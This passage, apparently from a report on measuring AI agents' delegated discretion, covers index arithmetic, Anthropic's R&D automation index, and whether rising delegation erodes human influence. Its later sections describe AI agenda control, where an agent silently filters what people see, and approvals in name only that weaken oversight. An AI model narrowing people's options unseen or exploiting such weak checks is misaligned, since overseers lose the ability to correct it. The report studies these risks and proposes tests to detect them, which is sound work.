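| Effect of the changed mix | 0.073 | −0.024 | 0.049 |

The last column uses unrounded figures. About 58% of the rise came from changed scores. The rest arose because errand agents, which have more discretion, gained weight relative to lending agents.

The formula also explains why the count-weighted mean fell from 0.46 to 0.39 in the same example. Errand agents' share of the count also grew, and this change in the mix raised the mean by 0.021. But changes within types lowered it by 0.087, because most agents ran errands and people gave those agents less discretion than before.

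### Types that appear and disappear

The split depends on how finely the statistician divides the agents. Suppose the first year's 100 lending agents all handle business loans and still score 0.10 in the second year. The 200 agents that firms added handle consumer loans and score 0.25. The average for all 300 is 0.20, as in the earlier example, but no lender has loosened its control over an existing agent.

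Consumer-loan agents have no score for the first year, so the formula above can't include them as a separate type. Economists have the same difficulty when they measure an industry's productivity, because firms open and close. Marc Melitz and Sašo Polanec published a solution in 2015, which for discretion becomes

$$\Delta D = (D_{S2} - D_{S1}) + e\,(D_{E2} - D_{S2}) + x\,(D_{S1} - D_{X1})$$

Here $S$ stands for types that exist in both years, $E$ for types that enter and $X$ for types that exit. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the year, $e$ is the entering types' share of the stake weight in the second year, and $x$ is the exiting types' share in the first. The formula follows from writing each year's mean as the mean of the continuing types plus an adjustment, for exit in the first year and for entry in the second. The second year's mean, for instance, is $(1-e)D_{S2} + eD_{E2}$, which equals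 $D_{S2} + e(D_{E2} - D_{S2})$.

In the example, the mean for the continuing types rises from 0.133 to 0.248. The new consumer-loan agents hold about half the stake weight but add only 0.001 to the overall mean, because their score is close to the others' average. Splitting the rise among the continuing types with the first formula gives −0.029 for changes within types and 0.143 for changes in the mix of types. The effect of changed permissions therefore goes from 0.067 to −0.029 only because the statistician separated two kinds of loan.

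A new type of agent can add a lot to the total even if it contributes little to the average. The consumer-loan agents, for example, account for 5,000 of the 9,880 units of stake-weighted discretion in the second year. The average can also rise because a type disappears. If agents with a score of 0.05 hold 20% of the weight and all others score 0.25, the average is 0.21. If firms then switch off the low-scoring agents and change nothing else, the average rises to 0.25.

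An office could avoid some of these problems by rescoring the same deployments a year later, much as price statisticians track the price of an identical product. But many agents exist for only minutes, and those still running after a year are unlikely to be typical, since firms will probably have switched off the ones that caused trouble.

### Chain-linking and drift

A fixed basket also goes out of date. By 2031, the types of agent that people used in 2026 might hold only a tenth of the stake weight. Price statisticians deal with this by chain-linking. They update the basket regularly, price the old and new baskets in the same period, and use that overlap to join the two series. If the index is 120 when they switch baskets, and the new basket costs 3% more a year later, the linked index is 120 × 1.03, or 123.6.

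A series on discretion could calculate the change within types from each year to the next, using up-to-date weights, and add up the results. This allows new types to enter once they have scores for two years in a row. But the method can produce a trend where none exists, an error called chain drift.

For example, shops might use agents to handle refunds. In November, these agents account for half of the stake weight and score 0.6. In December, the shops run many more of them, raising their share to 80%, but require approval for each refund, which lowers the score to 0.2. In January, the shops return to their November arrangements.

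If each link uses the weights of the month it starts from, the fall in December counts as 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.20 and the recovery in January as 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The chained series ends 0.12 higher than it began, although January is identical to November. After five such winters, the error would reach 0.60. Price indices have the same problem with supermarket sales, because shoppers buy much more of a product while it is cheap.

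Averaging the two months' weights removes the drift here, since both changes then count at 65%, but it doesn't always work over longer cycles. Linking one year to the next avoids most seasonal swings. The office could also compare the latest year directly with the first, at least for types that exist in both. A large gap between the direct and chained results would suggest drift.

### When the scoring model changes

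A scoring model will rarely stay in use for decades, so the office also needs a way to join scores from different models. The best approach is to keep a frozen set of old records (instructions, tool lists and permissions) and have each new model rescore it. If possible, the old model should also score some new records before its developer retires it. The averages might be as follows:

| | Old model | New model |
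|---|---|---|
| Records from 2026 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Records from 2027 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The old model's score for 2026 is 0.30 and the new model's score for 2027 is 0.36, an apparent rise of 0.06. But the new model scores the 2026 records at 0.33, so half of that rise comes from switching models. The other 0.03 is the rise measured by the new model alone, and adding it to the old model's 0.30 gives a linked figure of 0.33 for 2027. The old model measures a rise of only 0.02, which suggests that the two models' scores differ more for recent agents. An accurate report would give the rise as 0.02 to 0.03.

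One link for the overall average may not be enough. A new model might score errand agents 0.10 higher than the old one did and lending agents 0.10 lower. If the frozen set gives the two types equal weight, the differences cancel out and no correction seems needed. But if errand agents later hold 80% of the weight, the new model will overstate the average by 0.06. The office should therefore calculate a link for each type and add records from every year to the frozen set so that it includes new types.

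Errors in the links also add up. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.10, a link based on 2,000 records has a standard error of about 0.002. After ten changes of model, the combined error would be only about 0.007. A consistent bias is a bigger risk, because if every new model scored agents 0.01 too high and the frozen set didn't reveal it, the error would reach 0.10 after ten changes.

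The office could avoid a long chain by rescoring its whole archive with the latest model. It would then have to revise published figures, as statistical offices already do with GDP, and keep detailed records that privacy rules may require companies to delete. A new model might also score old records wrongly, as the classifiers trained on older EU laws seem to have done badly on newer ones.

Human coders can correct a scoring model's bias every year, but their standards may drift too. By 2030, letting an agent spend €500 without approval might seem ordinary to someone who would have called it generous in 2026. Mixing old records, with their dates removed, in with the new ones would help detect this drift.

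Researchers who track AI capabilities have a related problem, because new benchmarks keep replacing old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts benchmarks on a single scale without assuming how capabilities develop over time. A similar method could estimate how lenient each scoring model is, if the models score enough of the same records. A model that shared no records with any other could not be placed on the scale.

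### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Such a series already exists inside one company. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI divides an AI company's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI drew up the list from a literature review and brainstorming, then used its own judgement to rate how far AI had automated each task. Raj describes the main levels in *AI is now building AI*. At level 0, AI is not involved. At level 3, "collaborates", it does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, "leads",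 it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. In August, over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

The unit is a task, so each task needs a weight before the ratings can be combined into a share of all R&D. The Anthropic chart covered in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, goes back to August 2025, but the company drew up its basket of tasks only in July 2026. Using one basket for every month would prevent changes in the mix of work from moving the index, but the result would still depend on which month's basket the company used. Suppose Claude came to lead only one task, running evaluations, which made up 10% of the work in February and 30% in July. The index would rise from zero to 30% with July's weights,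 but only to 10% with February's.

AI could well cause such a shift, because people do more of a task when it becomes easier. In an August 2025 survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that they used Claude in 60% of their work, and that 27% of the work Claude assisted would not have been done otherwise. If both percentages measure work in the same way, 16 of every 100 units of work existed only because of Claude. Without those units, Claude's share would have been 44 out of 84, or 52%. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because AI changes what work a company does.

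Setting the threshold at level 4 also makes the change look more dramatic. Suppose autonomy varied across Anthropic's work along a bell curve with the same width in February and August. In August, 26% of the work was at level 4 or above, which puts the level 4 threshold 0.64 standard deviations above the average. Over 90% was at level 3 or above, which puts the level 3 threshold at least 1.28 standard deviations below the average. One level therefore spans at least 1.9 standard deviations. In February, just under 1% of the work was at level 4, so the level 4 threshold was about 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The average therefore rose by about 1.7 standard deviations between February and August, which is less than one level.

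The average would then have moved by about 1.7 standard deviations, or at most 0.9 of a level. On the widest curve that fits, the share at level 3 or above would have risen from about 34% to 90%, so it would have less than tripled, while the share at level 4 rose 26-fold. If February's true share was 0.1%, the average might have moved by as much as 1.3 levels. The change is substantial either way, but multiples calculated from a share near zero are misleading.

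Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies. But a constant error rate can't explain much of the jump. If the raters wrongly placed a fixed share of all work at level 4, that share was at most about 1%, because otherwise February's figure would have been higher.

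Errors near the threshold could matter more. By August, much of the work may have been just below level 4. If 60% of the work was there and raters mistakenly placed a quarter of that work at level 4, 15 of the 26 percentage points would be false. Outside raters could test this by scoring a random sample from both months, with extra cases near the threshold, without seeing the dates. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor the measurements. It could also publish the share of work at every level in each month, which would show how much the result depends on the threshold.

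Some outside evidence makes a real increase more plausible. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted much of the report, and faster progress doesn't confirm the 26%, since agents could speed up research while doing only what people specify. The estimate also depends on which models are included, rising from about 1.7 to 1.9 with recent internal models, according to thezvi.

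The index is better evidence that researchers delegate more of the smaller decisions within a task than that companies are handing over important ones. Even an accurate 26% would not mean that Claude makes a quarter of the company's important decisions, because at level 4 people still supervise the work, correct its course and approve the results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* is inconsistent on this point. It states in its summary that the rise means companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment, but in its main text that people still set the broad direction and control the consequential decisions to proceed or stop.

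A single percentage can also hide how those decisions are distributed. If a company has 100 research projects of equal size, a figure of 26% could mean that AI leads 26% of the work in each project, or all the work in 26 projects and none in the rest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore recommends reporting levels for each category of task and flagging any line of research in which AI leads every task. OpenAI uses the same list of tasks to report agents' success rates by category, but it doesn't report the level of automation, so the two companies' figures can't yet be compared.

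### Counting work or recording permissions

Most published measures of automation in AI companies count how much work agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that this risks measuring "quantity over quality". By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. For its work on the Navier–Stokes equation, a famous mathematics problem, the company ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. They generated 130 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. As with computing used as a stake weight, a more efficient model would lower such counts even if people delegated just as much.

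Shares of work, like the yes-or-no measure of delegation in US laws, can also get so close to their maximum that they can barely rise further. Claude already wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adopted in November 2026. Even safety figures depend on the unit counted. Anthropic, for example, counted decisions by research and engineering agents, and its monitor blocked one in 47,000 of them in August.

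*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures for companies to track together, because no single one follows automation perfectly. The measures include how researchers spend their time, how often people use AI in high-stakes decisions, what share of R&D spending goes to capital rather than labour, and what AI systems have permission to do. Chan and colleagues suggest that rising use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be especially worrying if defects in the AI's work also increased.

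Neither money nor time is a stable measure of delegation. If a company spends €100 million on computing and €100 million on staff, computing makes up half of the total. A 50% increase in the price of computing would raise that share to 60%, even if the company bought the same amount and delegated nothing more. Researchers' time is also ambiguous, because someone who spends less time writing code may be checking an agent's work or may have stopped checking it.

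Permission lists measure discretion more directly. If a company removes a rule that a person must approve large experiments, someone has decided to give agents more authority. The list of decisions that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends companies reserve for people would also record such changes directly. But a permission can come to allow more without anyone rewriting it. An agent that may use 1,000 hours of chip time a month can run twice as many experiments if next year's chips are twice as fast, so the company would have to report both the allowance and how much research it makes possible.

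## Would a rising figure mean that people are losing influence?

A rise wouldn't by itself prove that people are losing influence, because principals may be able to take back the authority they grant. Some researchers think such grants could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, but research on Congress suggests that principals can delegate a lot and stay in charge.

### How small grants could add up

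Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems need human work and thought. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and they have money mainly because employers need their labour. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour.

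If AI systems did most of the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. Workers nobody needs can't strike effectively, and people without wages have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits might resemble oil states, which depend little on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. Where markets or governments already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems might also pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

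Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses would reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more. Attempts to repair the damage could also backfire, because a state that supported everyone who had lost their wages would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, even if elections continued and politicians still passed the laws that AI systems drafted. People might grow richer during much of this process.

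The figure would capture the transfer of decisions to agents, which is one part of people's loss of influence, but it could miss their loss of economic leverage. If 10,000 agents that follow exact instructions replace 10,000 clerks, the clerks lose their wages and their power to strike, but total discretion hardly changes because the agents score close to zero.

A rise would also not confirm the later steps of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, agents might take over many decisions without making human work unnecessary.

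### The RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, analyse the loss of influence with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their report for the US research organisation RAND centres on decisive coalitions, sets of members who can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

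Suppose the five people on a charity's board award grants by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. In the model, AI can reduce these people's influence in three ways.

**Human disenfranchisement** means fewer people take part in decisions. If the charity lets an agent award small grants alone, the agent becomes the only decisive coalition for those grants. A count of granted discretion would include this change, because the charity has to give the agent permission.

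**AI enfranchisement** means that AI systems join the group that decides. If two agents join the board of five people with one vote each, a decision takes four of the seven votes, so four people can still settle it without the agents. But if the agents run on the same model and always vote alike, they determine the result whenever the people split three to two, which happens in 20 of the 32 ways the people can vote. A scorer could find the agents' votes in the board's rules, but an index that counts provisions and constraints wouldn't show how often those votes determine the result.

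**AI agenda control** means that AI systems choose which options people see. Suppose an agent reads 200 grant applications and passes ten to the board. The five board members still hold every vote, and a record of the voting rules would show the same ten human coalitions. But they can't fund any of the other 190 projects unless they look beyond the shortlist. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle mechanism because people don't know what the AI has excluded. The agent's discretion score would be low, since formally it can only read and recommend. If the board members asked a chatbot for a shortlist instead, the index would leave it out.

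The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictatorship would also meet that condition, so the coalition's membership matters. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* similarly distinguishes power concentrating in a few people from a general loss of human influence. The figure could rise in both cases. If a bank's agents decide on loans exactly as its directors wish, borrowers may lose influence to the directors rather than to the agents.

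### The case that principals stay in charge

Epstein and O'Halloran compare delegation by Congress to a firm's choice between making a part itself and buying it from a supplier. Legislators save time and gain expertise when they delegate, but they risk an agency pursuing aims they don't share. They delegate up to the point where the risks and benefits balance, add constraints, and adjust the delegation and the constraints as conditions change. Epstein and O'Halloran therefore call delegation "a self-regulating system". Delegation stayed roughly level in the postwar period while constraints increased, which is consistent with this.

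Keeping decisions away from an agent doesn't necessarily give the public more influence. In the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930, Congress set tariff rates in detail, and the industries concerned supplied many of them. Four years later, Congress let the President lower those tariffs in trade negotiations. A discretion index would have risen, even though ordinary voters had little control over the rates before the change.

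Control doesn't require constant supervision. Political scientists distinguish "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for complaints from the groups that an agency affects. A firm could give an AI agent wide authority and still control it well by acting on complaints.

### Does the argument carry over to AI?

In some ways, AI agents are easier to control than government agencies. Overturning an agency's decision by law requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and usually the President, whereas a firm can often switch off an AI agent in seconds. Payment software can also enforce a spending limit before any money moves, while a court usually acts only after an agency has made its decision.

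But firms, unlike Congress, have rivals that can replace them if they delegate too little. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. Suppose two delivery firms each earn €10 million a year while people approve their agents' decisions. If only one firm drops the approvals, it earns €13 million and the other earns €6 million. If both drop them, prices fall, mistakes increase and each earns €9 million. Each firm earns more without approvals whatever its rival does, so both drop them. Each has delegated in its own interest, yet both earn less than before. Competition could instead encourage oversight if customers or insurers rewarded it.

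Fire alarms, which rely on affected people to complain, may also work less well for AI agents than for regulators. An airline that dislikes a regulator's decision knows what happened and can lobby Congress. A job applicant may never learn that an AI agent rejected her, and the employer, unlike a member of Congress, doesn't need her vote.

There is some evidence that constraints lag behind delegation. A separate paper from RAND cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, in which only one in five companies said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The survey focused on companies already expanding their use of AI, and the companies rated themselves, so the result is weak evidence about firms in general.

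The self-regulation argument also assumes that principals can take back authority at a reasonable cost. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to do so in the model's end state: the AI systems in control would have to agree, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing systems embedded in many institutions would be complex and expensive. The last two problems could affect an ordinary firm much earlier. Suppose a firm finds that an agent, including its mistakes, costs €50,000 a year more than its former staff did. The firm can switch back at once if the staff are still there, but if it has to spend €300,000 on hiring and training replacements, switching back takes six years to pay for itself. The firm may then keep the agent, and its discretion score will stay high even though the firm regrets the grant.

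Epstein and O'Halloran's argument therefore seems most convincing when a grant of discretion is easy to reverse and the principal is the one harmed by mistakes, as with an agent that manages a family's diary. It is less convincing for lending or hiring, where firms compete and much of the harm falls on other people.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the formal right to make decisions from real authority, which depends on who has the relevant information. It lists overload and urgency among the factors that can increase a subordinate's real authority. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) asserts that formal authority always stays at the top, because a boss can overturn any subordinate's decision. By that standard, every AI agent has no formal authority, so a useful index has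 to consider whether anyone is likely to step in.

The index can be too low when reviewers are overloaded. Suppose a manager reads and judges all 50 of an agent's proposals each day. A year later, the agent makes 500 proposals a day, and she still reads 50 and approves the rest unread. In the earlier Lisbon trip example, the agent scored 0.3 with an approval step and 0.6 without one. With the same scores here, the effective average rises from 0.3 to 0.57, because nine in ten proposals now go through unchecked. The recorded score stays at 0.3 because nobody has changed the agent's permissions.

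Something similar may be happening in software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines code changes in open-source AI projects. Another person formally reviewed about 80% of the changes by ordinary contributors with no detected AI use, both in early 2024 and in the most recent quarters. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 rate. For changes that used AI, the rate was 36% of that baseline.

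Reviewers seem to have been overloaded, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that they became lazier. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. This comparison is rough because the samples differ. A record of only whether a review took place would not have shown the change.

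The index can also overstate how much influence people have lost. Suppose a warehouse lets an agent order up to €10,000 of stock without approval, and a manager checks the orders every evening and can cancel them for free. The agent might score 0.6, yet few orders that the manager would have rejected will go through. This kind of control requires that mistakes can be reversed, so it wouldn't work for an agent that sends confidential documents to customers.

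### What firms might do once the figure mattered

If regulators or customers judged firms by their discretion scores, firms could lower the scores without delegating any less. For example, an agent with a delegation ratio of 0.60 and three of Epstein and O'Halloran's fourteen kinds of constraint has a score of 0.47. Its owner could add a report that nobody reads, a consultation with a department that never objects, and an approval button that staff press automatically. These additions would bring the kinds of constraint to six and lower the score to 0.34, although the agent would decide as much as before. The owner could also remove the agent from the index by calling it an adviser and having staff carry out all its recommendations.

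Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Approvals in name only would therefore be most tempting where real approvals sacrifice the most value, such as in fast-moving markets. The figure could then fall in the industries where agents were gaining real authority. Some firms might instead exaggerate their agents' autonomy to impress investors.

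### No agreed danger level

Nobody has established how high the figure could safely go. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a different minimum level of human participation for each high-stakes area, such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure.

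ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that US law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for some urgent defensive situations. Inspectors could check compliance with such a rule, but someone with five seconds and no independent information about the target would still have little real authority.

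Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish metrics on the automation of their research, but neither has proposed a level at which those metrics would trigger limits. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, who were sceptical that anyone could define effective red lines for automated AI research. One respondent objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the underlying risk.

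Bodkin and colleagues propose testing instead whether people understand the work they approve. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they can show that they understand it. This provides a clear trigger for a pause without requiring anyone to decide how much automation is too much.

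A small number of audits could reveal widespread problems. If people would fail the audit on a quarter of all projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But if the failure rate were 10%, the chance would still be about 83%, so finding one failure is little help in estimating how common the problem is. The proposal is also untested in practice, and it needs expert auditors with months of access. That may be practical for a few AI companies, but not for every shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds.

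### Measures that would separate the two readings

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. But careful and careless reviewers can have the same override rate. If 2% of an agent's proposals are wrong and a careful reviewer rejects them all, her override rate is 2%. If 10% are wrong and a careless reviewer catches only a fifth of them, his rate is also 2%. Epstein and O'Halloran describe the same problem in research on Congress, where a lack of visible intervention could mean that agencies ignore legislators or that they obey them perfectly. The test with deliberately flawed proposals, described earlier, would distinguish the two reviewers, because the careful one would catch nearly all of the flawed proposals and the careless one about a fifth.

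Detecting agenda control requires a different test. The charity could add five randomly chosen rejected applications to the agent's shortlist of ten, without telling the board which ones they are. If the board almost never funds the added projects, the agent is probably applying the board's own standards. If it funds them as often as the others, the agent is excluding projects the board would have wanted. To run such tests, organisations need to keep the options their agents discard. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the company executive Tony Bader, recommends examining what AI systems rank, filter and set as the default, as well as recording who approves the result. The test can miss agenda control if years of AI shortlists have changed what the board looks for, because the board may then reject projects it would once have funded.

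Statisticians could test the self-regulation argument more directly by studying how principals respond to mistakes. If principals still adjust their grants, firms whose agents make serious mistakes should tighten permissions more than similar firms without such incidents. For example, if both groups started with an average score of 0.50 and only the affected firms' average fell, to 0.40, that would suggest that principals can still withdraw authority. If neither group's score changed, competition or the cost of switching back might be preventing firms from tightening permissions, although some firms may have fixed their agents in ways the score doesn't measure.

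Moon and Boudreaux also recommend assessing whether organisations could restore human decision-making. A bank could have its staff decide on loans without agents for one day every few months, and record how many applications they process and how many mistakes they make. Their performance might well decline if they stop practising. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learning a new programming library understood the code less well and were worse at debugging it when they used AI. Even a bank that did well in such a drill might depend on hiring experienced loan officers from its competitors, which wouldn't work if every bank needed them at once.
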